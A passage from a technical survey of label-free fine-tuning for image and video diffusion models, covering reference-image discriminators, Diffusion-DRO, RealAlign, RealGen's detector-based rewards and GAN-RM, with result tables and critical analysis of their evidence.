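In one experiment, Ganin and colleagues trained an agent to reproduce a particular handwritten digit and gave the target image to both the agent and the discriminator, the image counterpart of giving the discriminator the prompt. They compared the learned score with a fixed reward, the pixel distance to the target, which in theory is itself an optimal discriminator for this task. The agent trained on the learned score improved faster and reached a lower final pixel error than the agent trained directly on pixel distance. Two rewards with the same optimum can therefore differ greatly in how well they guide an agent toward it. A follow-up, *Unsupervised Doodling and Painting with Improved SPIRAL* (2019), found that giving a reward only at the end limited how many strokes the agent could learn to use.

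Fan and Lee applied the same arrangement to diffusion models in 2023, with denoising steps in place of brush strokes. Their reference set was the original training data and their generators took no prompts, so the only aim was to match the reference distribution. They measured success with FID, a distance between the image statistics of two collections, where lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, fine-tuning lowered the FID of a 10-step sampler from 29.43 to 2.28, compared with 3.03 for the full 1,000-step model. On the face dataset CelebA, it fell from 28.98 to 2.01, compared with 3.26 for the full model. These are strong results in the setting that best fits the method's theory, with plenty of reference data and no prompts.

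This earlier work limits what later papers can claim as new. Fan and Lee claim to have been the first to train diffusion models with reinforcement learning, which is compatible with SPIRAL because SPIRAL had no diffusion model. Mao and colleagues call Adv-GRPO the first reinforcement learning framework with an adversarial reward that uses high-quality reference images to train a text-to-image model and its reward model together. This claim can hold only for text-to-image models, because SPIRAL had already combined reference images, reinforcement learning and a jointly trained discriminator, and Fan and Lee had done the same with a pretrained diffusion model.

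## Reference images and videos in place of preference labels

A preference label records a person's judgement that one output is better than another, either as a direct choice or as ratings that imply an order. A fine-tuning method is label-free if its training data contain no such labels. Someone still has to choose the references, however. A label-free method depends on preference labels indirectly if a model trained on people's choices or ratings selects its references, sorts its examples or supplies its discriminator's starting weights.

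| Reference source | How people's judgement enters |
|---|---|
| Real images or clips with no quality filter | Through what people chose to record and publish |
| Photographs filtered for beauty | Through the ratings behind the filter |
| Images from a stronger generator | Through that generator's own fine-tuning, if it used preferences |
| Outputs ranked by a preference model | Through the choices that trained the model |
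| Users' favourites among generated images | Directly |

Users' favourites are not label-free, because each one won a recorded comparison, even if the data omits the losing images. The other sources can all meet the definition of label-free, though most inherit labels.

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes HPDv3, a dataset whose reference photographs were selected using annotations. The team collected about 5 million images from the internet to find the most attractive. The usual open-source aesthetic predictor favoured oil paintings, so they trained a replacement on 20,000 annotated images. They discarded everything that scored below 4.0 and kept the best of each category, which left 57,759 photographs, little more than 1% of the total. A discriminator trained on these photographs needs no preference comparisons, but the 20,000 annotations determine what it treats as a good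 example.

When the reference images come from a stronger generator, such as Qwen-Image in Adv-GRPO, the influence of human preference labels is harder to trace. If the stronger generator's developers tuned it on human choices, any generator that learns to match its images also picks up those preferences.

A discriminator initialised from PickScore depends indirectly on human preference labels, even if its references don't. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, which contains 584,000 pairs by Ma and colleagues' count. If developers keep PickScore's scoring layer, the discriminator's first rewards are the same as PickScore's. Later training to separate references from outputs changes the weights, but it won't necessarily remove learned preferences that don't help with that task.

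When automatic scorers sort videos into good and bad, how much human preference enters the sorting depends on the scorer. A scorer that measures how far pixels move between frames contains no learned preference, only the developer's decision that more motion is better, whereas a scorer fitted to people's ratings of clips reflects the preferences in those ratings.

Methods that use no preference labels can still require human work, such as checking each reference on its own. *RealDPO* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used real clips of everyday actions as the winners in DPO and the generator's own clips as the losers. A vision-language model first removed poor or irrelevant real clips, and annotators then checked that each remaining one showed the right action and nothing misleading.

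Some methods avoid choosing between images. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) describes one that pairs an image's true prompt with a similar but mismatched prompt from a language model. These pairs can teach a model to follow the prompt, but they don't show which of two equally accurate images looks better.

### Diffusion-DRO: the generator as its own reward model

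References don't always require a separate discriminator. Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, start from the requirement that a reward model $R$ should give reference images a higher average score than the generator's current output. An adversarial method would train one network to meet this requirement, train the generator against it, and repeat. Their method, Diffusion-DRO, merges the two steps by giving the reward a particular form:

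$$R_\phi(x,c) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(x\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen original generator, $\pi_\phi$ is a trainable copy of it, and $x$ stands for a whole denoising path. $Z(c)$ depends only on the prompt. The best generator for any reward under a KL penalty is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{R/\beta}/Z$, as in the earlier derivation for a frozen discriminator. Substituting the new reward gives

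$$\pi^*(x\mid c) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)}{Z(c)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\phi(x\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)}\cdot Z(c) = \pi_\phi(x\mid c)$$

The network that defines the reward is therefore already the best generator for that reward, and training the reward model also trains the generator.

In practice, the log ratios become differences in denoising error. Let $a$ be the amount by which $\pi_\phi$ has a lower error than the original model on a noisy reference image. Let $b$ be the same quantity on a noisy sample from the current generator, where the target is the noise that the current generator itself predicts. The loss is

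$$\mathcal{L} = \max(m,\; b-a)$$

Training raises $a$ and lowers $b$, so the network gets better at denoising references and moves away from its own earlier predictions. Suppose the threshold $m$, a small negative number, is −0.001. If $a=0.0004$ and $b=-0.0002$, then $b-a$ is −0.0006 and training continues. Once $a$ reaches 0.0009 and $b$ reaches −0.0003, $b-a$ is −0.0012, so the loss stays at −0.001 and the gradient is zero. Without a threshold, the network could keep lowering the loss by making increasingly strange predictions on its own samples.

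The algorithm copies $\pi_\phi$ into the sampling generator at regular intervals, so the negative examples come from a recent version of the model. Wu and colleagues warn that copying too often leaves the model too little time to learn the difference between references and samples, while copying too rarely makes it overfit to old samples. The method needs no discriminator, but it needs this additional copy of the generator.

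Raising $a$ alone would be ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so comparing Diffusion-DRO with supervised fine-tuning on the same images shows what the negative samples add. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Diffusion-DRO's image had the higher PickScore for 71.2% of test prompts and the higher ImageReward for 57.8%. In a user study, people preferred its images to the untuned model's 75% of the time. Wu and colleagues removed the reward model from the training loop, partly to avoid reward hacking, but they still used a preference model to select the references, which were the 500 generated images from Pick-a-Pic with the highest HPSv2 scores.

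*Direct Discriminative Optimization* (2025) makes a similar substitution in the adversarial loss. The ideal discriminator depends on a ratio of two likelihoods, so the method builds its discriminator from the likelihood of the generator being trained. With unlimited capacity, the generator that minimises the discriminator's loss matches the data distribution.

### RealAlign: photographs against damaged copies

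In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) applied Diffusion-DRO to photographs. Their method, RealAlign, uses the photographs as the winning images. They point out that even the winners in Pick-a-Pic often contain visible faults or unnatural colours. A label that ranks one flawed image above another doesn't give the generator an example of a good image.

The process starts with 25,096 photographs from HPDv3 and keeps the 10,475 with above-average colourfulness, to remove flat or low-contrast images. A saliency network, U²-Net, then finds the most eye-catching region of each photograph. An inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 redraws that region from the caption and leaves the rest unchanged. Because this model is fairly weak, the new region usually has worse texture or structure, or fits the caption less well. Each photograph is then paired with its damaged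 version, which has the same layout and background.

RealAlign uses PickScore, a preference model, to make the final selection. It keeps a pair only if the photograph's score exceeds the copy's by more than 0.02, which leaves 4,041 pairs, and then takes the 512 whose photographs score highest. The pipeline takes about 52 hours on one consumer graphics card, nearly all of it for inpainting. Chen and colleagues describe it as fully automatic, with no human annotation, but it still depends indirectly on human labels through PickScore and the aesthetic filter behind HPDv3. The 0.02 threshold is meant to remove pairs in which the damage is too slight to see, but it also removes those in which the damaged copy scores higher, so the training set contains only pairs in which PickScore rates the photograph above the copy.

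Training has two stages. The first uses Diffusion-DRO, with the photographs as references and the generator's current samples as negatives, and runs for 1,600 steps on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3,200 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The second applies ordinary Diffusion-DPO to the 512 pairs, for 1,000 steps on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 500 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The first stage is included because training directly on the pairs can be unstable when the photographs are very different from the generator's initial samples.

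Chen and colleagues compared RealAlign to Diffusion-DPO, which was trained on Pick-a-Pic's human labels. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic prompts and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on DrawBench, another prompt set. DeQA estimates technical image quality. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Generator and method | Training pairs | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | DeQA | Aesthetic |
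|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, untuned | – | 20.65 | 0.16 | 5.98 | 3.70 | 5.48 |
| 1.5, Diffusion-DPO | 851,000 | 21.03 | 0.33 | 6.80 | 3.78 | 5.59 |
| 1.5, RealAlign | 512 | 21.04 | 0.38 | 7.33 | 3.96 | 5.64 |
| 3.5 Medium, untuned | – | 22.42 | 0.79 | 10.03 | 4.09 | 5.44 |
| 3.5 Medium, Diffusion-DPO | 851,000 | 22.70 | 0.97 | 10.79 | 3.96 | 5.44 |
| 3.5 Medium, RealAlign | 512 | 22.80 | 1.08 | 12.77 | 4.26 | 5.55 |

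RealAlign matches or beats Diffusion-DPO on every score here using a tiny fraction of the pairs. On a sixth score, UnifiedReward, the two are nearly tied on 3.5 Medium (3.46 against 3.47).

The PickScore and HPSv3 columns are weaker evidence than they look. PickScore was also used to help choose the photographs the generator was trained on. HPSv3, which shows the largest lead over Diffusion-DPO, was trained partly on comparisons between HPDv3's photographs and generated images, and RealAlign's references come from the same photographs. DeQA was not used to select the data, and on 3.5 Medium, training on human labels lowered the DeQA score while RealAlign raised it.

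People also preferred RealAlign. Eighteen participants compared images for 60 prompts, and a majority vote decided the winner for each. The 3.5 Medium model tuned with RealAlign beat the untuned model on 11 of the 15 prompts in both anime and concept art. It beat Diffusion-DPO on 9 of the anime prompts and 10 of the concept-art prompts. The samples are small, but they are some evidence that tuning with photographs can improve images in non-photographic styles.

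On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the first stage alone raised HPSv3 from 5.98 to 6.83 but DeQA only from 3.70 to 3.75. The second stage alone raised HPSv3 only to 6.11 but DeQA to 3.93. Moving toward the photographs thus seems to improve preference-model scores, while contrasting the photographs with damaged copies mainly improves technical quality. The exact kind of damage matters little, since replacing the damaged copies with complete images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from the captions gave nearly the same results.

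The best test of whether RealAlign depends on PickScore is a run without the colour filter, the 0.02 rule or the final ranking. In that run, PickScore rose by 0.23 instead of 0.39 and ImageReward by 0.06 instead of 0.22, but DeQA rose by 0.24, almost as much as before. So selection with PickScore accounts for a good part of the gain on preference models and very little of the gain in technical quality. Even this run depends on the ratings behind HPDv3. Increasing the references from 256 pairs to 512 improved most scores, but larger sets added little. GAN-RM, which uses a separate discriminator, works with a similar number, 500 images.

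### Real clips against edited copies

*Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea earlier to video, with simpler damage. Its method avoids generating clips for training, because a single 720p clip from the generator CogVideoX can take 550 seconds on a high-end graphics card. It uses real clips as winners and edited copies as losers. Some copies play backwards or have a block of frames shuffled. Others have blur, colour shifts or added noise, and a third group combines both kinds of damage. The loss is a DPO loss plus a supervised term on the real clip that keeps the generator close to real video.

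The paper uses "discriminator" to mean a person or model that ranks generated clips, not the classifier in an adversarial network. Its method has neither. An editing rule decides which clip loses, so this step involves no preference model.

In a study where 30 participants rated clips from 1 to 5, the method raised CogVideoX-2B's motion quality from 2.32 to 3.93. Supervised fine-tuning reached 2.92 and tended to produce nearly static clips. The method also raised visual quality from 3.12 to 3.51, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 2.98. Agreement with the text barely changed.

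Diffusion-DRO takes its negatives from the current generator, so they contain that generator's actual faults, whereas edited clips contain only the faults someone programmed. If a generator makes hands melt into cups but never plays motion backwards, reversed clips give it no direct information about hands. Cheng, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their edits imitate real generation faults imperfectly. An edit also may not make a clip worse. A swinging pendulum looks just as real in reverse, but the loss still treats the reversed copy as the loser.

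RealDPO uses the generator's own faulty clips as negative examples, which requires sampling three of them in advance for each real clip. In its user study, which converted rankings of five methods into win rates, RealDPO scored 73.3% for overall quality, against 65.6% for the untuned model and 58.2% for supervised fine-tuning. Both video studies found that real clips work better with negative examples than alone, although each tested its own method.

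### Do curated references already express preferences?

Chen and colleagues justify their use of photographs by arguing that real images already reflect human judgement, because people selected them. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. People publish and keep images that they like more often than images that they don't.
2. Their taste resembles that of the people who will use the generator.
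3. The more people like an image, the more this selection increases its share of the collection.
4. The references differ from the generator's output mainly because of this selection.

If all four hold, training a generator to match the references should also make its images more popular with users.

There is a mathematical basis for the third premise. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, model a user who sees several images from a generator and keeps one, as Midjourney users do when they enlarge one image out of four. The chance of keeping an image is proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r$ measures how much the user likes it. As the number of candidates grows, the distribution of kept images approaches

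$$p_{\mathrm{kept}}(x) = p_{\mathrm{pool}}(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r}]}$$

where $p_{\mathrm{pool}}$ is the distribution before selection. This is the same result as maximising $r$ with a KL coefficient of 1. Suppose half of the pool is portraits, and users rate portraits one unit above everything else. With four candidates, portraits make up 68% of the kept images. The limit is 73%.

The trouble is with the fourth premise. In Ferbach and colleagues' model, the pool is the generator's own output, but photographs come from a different pool, namely everything that photographers shot. An ideal discriminator's logit then has two parts:

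$$\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{kept}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{gen}}(x)} = r(x) + \log\frac{p_{\mathrm{pool}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{gen}}(x)} + \mathrm{constant}$$

The discriminator's logit reflects both what people like and differences between cameras and generators that have nothing to do with taste. Suppose illustrations make up 1% of the references and 20% of the generator's output. An illustration would get a logit of −3.0 and a photograph 0.2, so the discriminator would penalise illustrations heavily even if people liked them as much as photographs.

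RealAlign's experiments suggest that real images are not always the best references. Chen and colleagues also ran the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with popular AI-generated images from the sharing site Civitai. Using these as references gave better results than using photographs on all six scores, including HPSv3 (8.67 against 7.33) and DeQA (4.01 against 3.96). Popularity on Civitai reflects people's choices, so this version is not label-free. Most of the scores also come from preference models that were trained largely on generated images and may be biased towards their look. The comparison counts against the idea that realism makes a reference useful, though it doesn't show that people would prefer the results.

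The second premise, shared taste, is doubtful for any collection that passed through an aesthetic filter. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, audited the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which Ma and colleagues found scores oil paintings too highly. At a score of 6.5, a common threshold for high quality, it accepted 208 of 214 paintings by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris street scenes, but only one of 762 by Picasso. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings passed, nor did any of the Metropolitan Museum's African, Islamic or Egyptian works. Images whose captions mention women passed more often than chance, and those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people passed less often. The ratings used to train the predictor came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. Retraining on new annotations, as Ma and colleagues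 did, may correct a particular bias, but the filter then reflects the new annotators' taste.

Ranking references with a preference model can add other biases. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that people tend to rate images with more attractive faces higher, even when the images are equally or less faithful, and that preference models inherit this bias. A reference set chosen by such a model could teach a generator to make faces more attractive when the prompt doesn't call for it.

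References can also become too narrow in style, especially if developers repeat the selection. Ferbach and colleagues prove that a generator retrained only on users' picks from its own output eventually makes only the highest-scoring images. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users whose tastes drift toward what the generator shows them. In this model, a kind of image takes over completely if it starts with a large enough share of the output and already matches users' tastes closely enough. Mixing in enough outside reference data in every round prevents this and leads to the same stable outcome from any starting point. Picks from a generator's own output separate what people like from the differences between camera and generated images, but developers need outside references to keep repeated training from collapsing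 onto a single style.

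## Discriminators fixed in advance or refitted between rounds

The quickest way to get a discriminator is to use an existing one. Researchers have already built many detectors that classify images as real or AI-generated. *RealGen* (Ye, Zhu et al., 2025) used two of these detectors as a reward, training a generator to make images that the detectors classify as real. Both detectors stayed frozen throughout training.

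The motive was that preference models don't measure realism. A candid snapshot can look real and still get a low score because it isn't attractive. Ye, Zhu and colleagues also note that HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish images and PickScore to purple ones. Hong and colleagues found that the common rewards for aesthetics, human preference and agreement with the prompt don't penalise structural faults in an image.

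### RealGen's reward

The first detector, Forensic-Chat, is a vision-language model that looks for visible signs of generation, such as greasy skin, faulty hands or an unnatural background blur. It answers in words, so its reward is the probability that it answers "real" when the only choices are "real" and "fake". The second, OmniAID, looks for traces that people mostly can't see, such as odd frequencies and noise patterns. Its reward is one minus the probability that the image is fake. Long-CLIP provides a third score, which measures how well the image fits the prompt. Without this score, the generator could make its images more realistic by ignoring difficult requests.

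The three scores have different scales, so RealGen normalises each one within the group of $N$ samples before adding them up:

$$A_i = \sum_{k}\frac{r_i^k - \mathrm{mean}(r_1^k,\dots,r_N^k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1^k,\dots,r_N^k)}$$

Here $k$ indexes the three rewards, and GRPO uses the sum as the advantage. A hypothetical group of four images illustrates a side effect.

| Image | Forensic-Chat | OmniAID | Long-CLIP | Advantage |
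|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.020 | 0.29 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.026 | 0.31 | +1.34 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.024 | 0.33 | +0.45 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.022 | 0.35 | −0.45 |

Forensic-Chat gives image A by far the highest probability of being real, yet A has the lowest advantage. OmniAID's scores differ by at most 0.006, but after normalisation this gap counts as much as Forensic-Chat's gap of 0.60. Normalisation removes the need to choose weights for the three rewards, but it gives a detector that barely separates the images as much influence as one that separates them clearly. Wang and colleagues described this problem for single rewards and called it illusory advantage.

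### Training the prompt rewriter, then the generator

RealGen combines a language model (Qwen3-4B), which rewrites the user's prompt, with an image generator (FLUX.1-dev). Both first go through a supervised warm-up. The training data come mainly from the photographs in HPDv3, so RealGen also depends indirectly on the annotations behind that collection's aesthetic filter.

In the first stage of reinforcement learning, FLUX.1-dev stays frozen. The rewriter turns each prompt into several longer versions, FLUX.1-dev makes an image from each, and GRPO trains the rewriter to favor the versions that led to high-scoring images. The rewriter learned to add scene details, ask for imperfections, and append phrases such as "shot on iPhone".

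In the second stage, the rewriter stays frozen and GRPO trains a small set of added weights in FLUX.1-dev. Ye, Zhu and colleagues had to change how Flow-GRPO samples its training images. Images from a shortened or fully random denoising run tend to be noisy and blurred, and the detectors score them inaccurately because their training data contained few such images. RealGen instead runs the complete denoising process and adds randomness only during a few consecutive steps. Some short prompts go through the rewriter in this stage and others go straight to the generator, so that the generator learns to handle both. The reinforcement learning takes only about 230 steps.

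### Results on RealBench

Ye, Zhu and colleagues also built a benchmark, RealBench, from 1,000 photographs with captions, many of them portraits. Each generator makes images from the captions, and several detectors estimate the probability that the images are real. The reward did not use two of these detectors: Effort, another expert detector, and GPT-5, a general vision-language model instructed to look for common faults. GPT-5 also compares pairs of images for the same caption and must pick the more realistic one. A 50% win rate against photographs would mean that GPT-5 picks the generated image as often as the real one.

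| Model | Forensic-Chat | OmniAID | Effort | GPT-5 score | Win rate against photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 40.91 | 21.32 | 14.85 | 43.03 | 12.61 |
| Tuned with PickScore | – | – | 12.75 | 45.15 | 22.96 |
| Tuned with HPSv2.1 | – | – | 11.46 | 39.00 | 19.12 |
| FLUX-Krea | 57.10 | 32.44 | 18.42 | 79.44 | 37.60 |
| SRPO | 64.14 | 40.09 | 24.73 | 81.29 | 40.70 |
| RealGen, no rewriting | 70.59 | 37.85 | 31.71 | 92.79 | 43.41 |
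| RealGen, with rewriting | 80.84 | 47.20 | 38.35 | 96.73 | 50.15 |

RealGen's gains over FLUX.1-dev are large in every column, but the first two columns are the weakest evidence because RealGen trained on those scores. *NormGuard*, a 2026 paper on generators tuned with preference models, uses Forensic-Chat as a separate check on realism, but Forensic-Chat can't serve that purpose for RealGen.

Effort's rise from 14.85 to 31.71 shows that the generator did more than exploit quirks of the two detectors in its reward. But it may have exploited weaknesses that many detectors share. *Where Detectors Fail* (Cao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tuned a generator to evade each of three detectors separately and found that the resulting images largely overlapped in the feature space of one of those detectors. If Effort has similar weaknesses, it isn't a fully independent test. Effort's scores are also a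 poor guide to realism across different generators. The commercial model Nano-Banana beats photographs in 42.17% of GPT-5's comparisons but scores only 11.74 on Effort, while FLUX-Pro wins 18.20% and scores 20.94.

Detectors also seem to respond to visible quality. Cao and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version others fine-tuned for photorealism, using the same prompts, seeds and settings. Most detectors did well on the original and much worse on the photorealistic version, although nobody had trained it to evade them.

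The win rate is the most direct measure of realism in the table, but GPT-5 judged the images, not people, so the results reflect any biases GPT-5 has. RealGen's lead is also smaller over the best alternative than over the base model. That alternative, SRPO, tunes a generator with human preference models and reaches 40.70, less than three points below RealGen without rewriting.

It is harder to establish how much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning. A warm-up on photographs should make images more photographic by itself, and the comparison of rewards doesn't include a model that had only the warm-up. The nearest controls are the runs with PickScore and HPSv2.1. If they used the same warm-up, replacing the preference reward with the detector reward accounts for 20 to 24 points of the win rate against photographs. That doesn't measure the warm-up's contribution, because the preference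 rewards may have undone part of it. Ye, Zhu and colleagues found that those rewards pushed images towards cartoonish or artistic styles.

Rewriting adds another seven points to the win rate but lowers the preference scores. Without rewriting, RealGen scores almost the same as the base model on both PickScore (23.58 against 23.59) and HPSv3 (13.61 against 13.58). With rewriting, its scores fall to 21.75 and 11.11. The version that GPT-5 rates most realistic therefore scores lowest on the preference models, which fits the argument that the two kinds of reward measure different things.

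### A frozen classifier trained on the generator's own output

Forensic-Chat and OmniAID were trained on general collections of real and synthetic images, so their scores don't estimate the density ratio between the references and FLUX.1-dev's output. A frozen discriminator has to supply that ratio for fine-tuning to reach the exact optimum at a KL coefficient of 1. Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) came closer to the theory in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*. They trained a linear classifier on features from the pretrained vision network DINOv2 to separate ImageNet photographs from one generator's samples, then froze it and used its logit as the reward.

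They did this for four generators that take a class label, such as "koala", instead of a written prompt. For one of them, SiT, FID fell from 9.38 to 2.62. These figures are for sampling without guidance, which is a common technique for strengthening the effect of the label. With the best guidance setting, the untuned models were already much closer to the photographs, and the gains were smaller. Scores from four preference models, none of which were used in the training, also rose for every generator.

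Beltran-Velez and colleagues multiply the reward by $\lambda$, the inverse of the KL coefficient. Theory recommends $\lambda = 1$, but the distance to the photographs was lowest with $\lambda$ between 5 and 10. At 20 the generator covered less of the variety in the photographs, and by 40 it had overfitted to the classifier and collapsed. A likely reason for the high optimum is that, at larger weights, they added a penalty to smooth the classifier. Smoothing shrinks the differences between logits, so the same correction needs a larger weight. The penalty made results worse at $\lambda = 1$ and prevented collapse at 10, which fits this explanation.

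A more accurate classifier isn't necessarily a better reward. Beltran-Velez and colleagues also trained a discriminator from scratch. It classified 95% of new images correctly but worked worst as a reward, probably because it relied on traces that have little to do with how an image looks. RealGen's use of OmniAID has the same risk, since some of the traces it penalises are invisible.

### What happens to the detectors

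A detector can give evidence of an image's origin only if it scores generated images differently from photographs. Training a generator against the detector removes that difference for that generator's images. Forensic-Chat gave FLUX.1-dev's images an average 41% probability of being real before tuning, and 81% after tuning and with rewriting. Anyone who relied on Forensic-Chat to identify these images would now miss many more of them.

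Detectors often fail even on generators that were not trained against them. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports accuracies between 49% and 76% for twelve detectors on images from GPT-Image-2, although four of them exceed 95% on the older Stable Diffusion 1.4. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) tested 18 detectors on video, and none caught more than 15% of the fakes at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of real clips.

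Some detectors avoid this conflict because they don't look for signs of AI. *Human detectors are surprisingly powerful reward models* (2026) scores how plausible the people in a generated video look and uses that score in GRPO.

Developers can also repair a detector by retraining it on the images that evade it. Cao and colleagues did this with ResNet-50, a standard network, and raised its average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 63.5% to 78.1%. Two more rounds of tuning the generator and retraining the detector added only 1.3 and 0.7 points. They wanted better detection, but retraining can also keep the detector useful as a reward while the generator changes.

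### GAN-RM: a small classifier and 500 references

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) used retraining for this purpose in *Fake it till You Make it*, half a year before RealGen. Their reward model, GAN-RM, learns to distinguish a small reference set from the current generator's output, and they train a new version after each round of fine-tuning.

For image quality, the references are 500 pictures from JourneyDB, a collection of images made with the commercial generator Midjourney. The negative examples are an equal number of the generator's own images, made from other prompts. CLIP's frozen image encoder turns each picture into 50 vectors. GAN-RM joins the vector that summarises the whole picture to the average of all 50, which gives 1,536 numbers, and passes them through a small network with about 7 million trainable weights. The output $\hat y$ is the probability that the picture is a reference.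 Training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal D}\big[y\log\hat y + (1-y)\log(1-\hat y)\big]$$

where $y$ is 1 for references and 0 for generated images. Like the DINO head in Adv-GRPO, the classifier doesn't receive the prompt.

A thousand pictures are few for a network of this size, so Liu, Zhan and colleagues add more examples through what they call rank-based bootstrapping. The generator makes images from further prompts, and the first version of the classifier ranks them. Low-scoring images become extra negatives with a label of 0. The highest-scoring images become extra positives, with a label that falls with their rank $r$:

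$$y = e^{-\alpha r}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.01, the top image would get a label of 0.99, the 50th 0.61 and the 100th 0.37. The classifier then trains again on all the examples together.

Bootstrapping makes the score harder to interpret because it treats some of the generator's own images as partly positive, so even a perfect classifier would no longer estimate the density ratio between references and output. The first classifier's mistakes can also carry over to the second. If the first gave higher scores to dark backgrounds, dark images would enter the second training set as positives. The measured benefit is small. When the classifier picked the best of ten images, the average ImageReward was 0.048 without bootstrapping and 0.071 with it. Averaging several saved versions of the plain classifier gave 0.067, almost as much, without any pseudo-labels.

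### Three uses of the scores and the multi-round algorithm

For each prompt, the generator makes ten images and GAN-RM scores them. The simplest use of the scores is to show the user the highest-scoring image and leave the generator unchanged. The highest-scoring images can also be used for supervised fine-tuning, or the best and worst of each ten can be paired as winner and loser for DPO. The image-quality experiments used 20,000 such pairs for training, which required generating about 200,000 images. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, sampling took 24 hours on four graphics cards and training took two hours.

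The multi-round version repeats the whole process:

1. The current generator makes new images.
2. A new classifier learns to separate these images from the same 500 references, with bootstrapping.
3. This classifier scores ten images for each prompt and selects the best and worst.
4. Supervised fine-tuning or DPO on the selected images produces the next generator.

The classifier is frozen within a round and updated between rounds, so images that exploit it in one round become negative examples in the next.

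### How GAN-RM performed

Liu, Zhan and colleagues compared GAN-RM with Diffusion-DPO, which was trained on about a million human choices. Higher scores are better, except for FID, where lower is better.

| Generator and method | FID | ImageReward | PickScore | HPS | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, untuned | 72.06 | −0.040 | 19.460 | 0.277 | 0.698 |
| 1.5, Diffusion-DPO | 68.15 | 0.180 | 19.869 | 0.281 | 0.709 |
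| 1.5, GAN-RM, best of ten | 68.51 | 0.072 | 19.650 | 0.282 | 0.703 |
| 1.5, GAN-RM, supervised | 64.98 | 0.217 | 19.980 | 0.284 | 0.720 |
| 1.5, GAN-RM, DPO | 63.61 | 0.240 | 20.032 | 0.281 | 0.710 |
| SDXL, untuned | 62.83 | 0.790 | 21.235 | 0.293 | 0.744 |
| SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | 63.24 | 1.033 | 21.628 | 0.301 | 0.765 |
| SDXL, GAN-RM, best of ten | 62.05 | 0.890 | 21.311 | 0.297 | 0.753 |
| SDXL, GAN-RM, supervised | 61.74 | 0.915 | 21.275 | 0.297 | 0.756 |
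| SDXL, GAN-RM, DPO | 61.95 | 0.893 | 21.305 | 0.296 | 0.753 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, GAN-RM with DPO matches or beats Diffusion-DPO on every score, including PickScore, which was trained on the same human preferences as Diffusion-DPO. The FID result is less impressive because it measures distance to JourneyDB, the set of Midjourney images that also supplied GAN-RM's references. Any method that copies Midjourney's look should do well on it.

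The DPO row for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is also the result of three rounds. The scores after each one are:

| Round | FID | ImageReward | PickScore | HPS | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.20 | 0.099 | 19.631 | 0.279 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 64.98 | 0.223 | 19.960 | 0.281 | 0.706 |
| 3 | 63.61 | 0.240 | 20.032 | 0.282 | 0.710 |

After one round, GAN-RM is behind Diffusion-DPO on every metric except FID, and its CLIPScore is slightly below that of the untuned model. The first two rounds bring nearly all of the improvement in ImageReward, and the second alone brings more than half of the improvement in PickScore. GAN-RM's success on this generator therefore depends on repeated training, with new samples and a new classifier each round. None of these runs keeps the first classifier for later rounds, so they don't show how much replacing it matters.

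On SDXL, a larger and better generator, Diffusion-DPO is clearly ahead of GAN-RM on all four scores other than FID. GAN-RM's DPO fine-tuning also adds little there over picking the best of ten images. It scores slightly lower on PickScore and HPS and slightly higher on ImageReward, though the fine-tuned generator needs to make only one image per request. The gains may be small because SDXL's output was already closer to the references, which leaves the classifier less to correct.

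In a user study, 14 people not involved in the research compared images for 50 prompts and preferred the DPO-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the untuned model 74.4% of the time. This is good evidence that the method improves that generator, but the participants didn't compare the method with Diffusion-DPO.

GAN-RM needs few references. After one round of DPO, FID was 66.98 with 50 references, 66.20 with 250 and 66.13 with 500. The number of samples per prompt matters more. FID was 71.67 with two samples, barely better than the untuned model's 72.06, but fell to 69.30 with six and 66.20 with ten. With only two samples, the best and worst are often similar, so the pairs carry little information.

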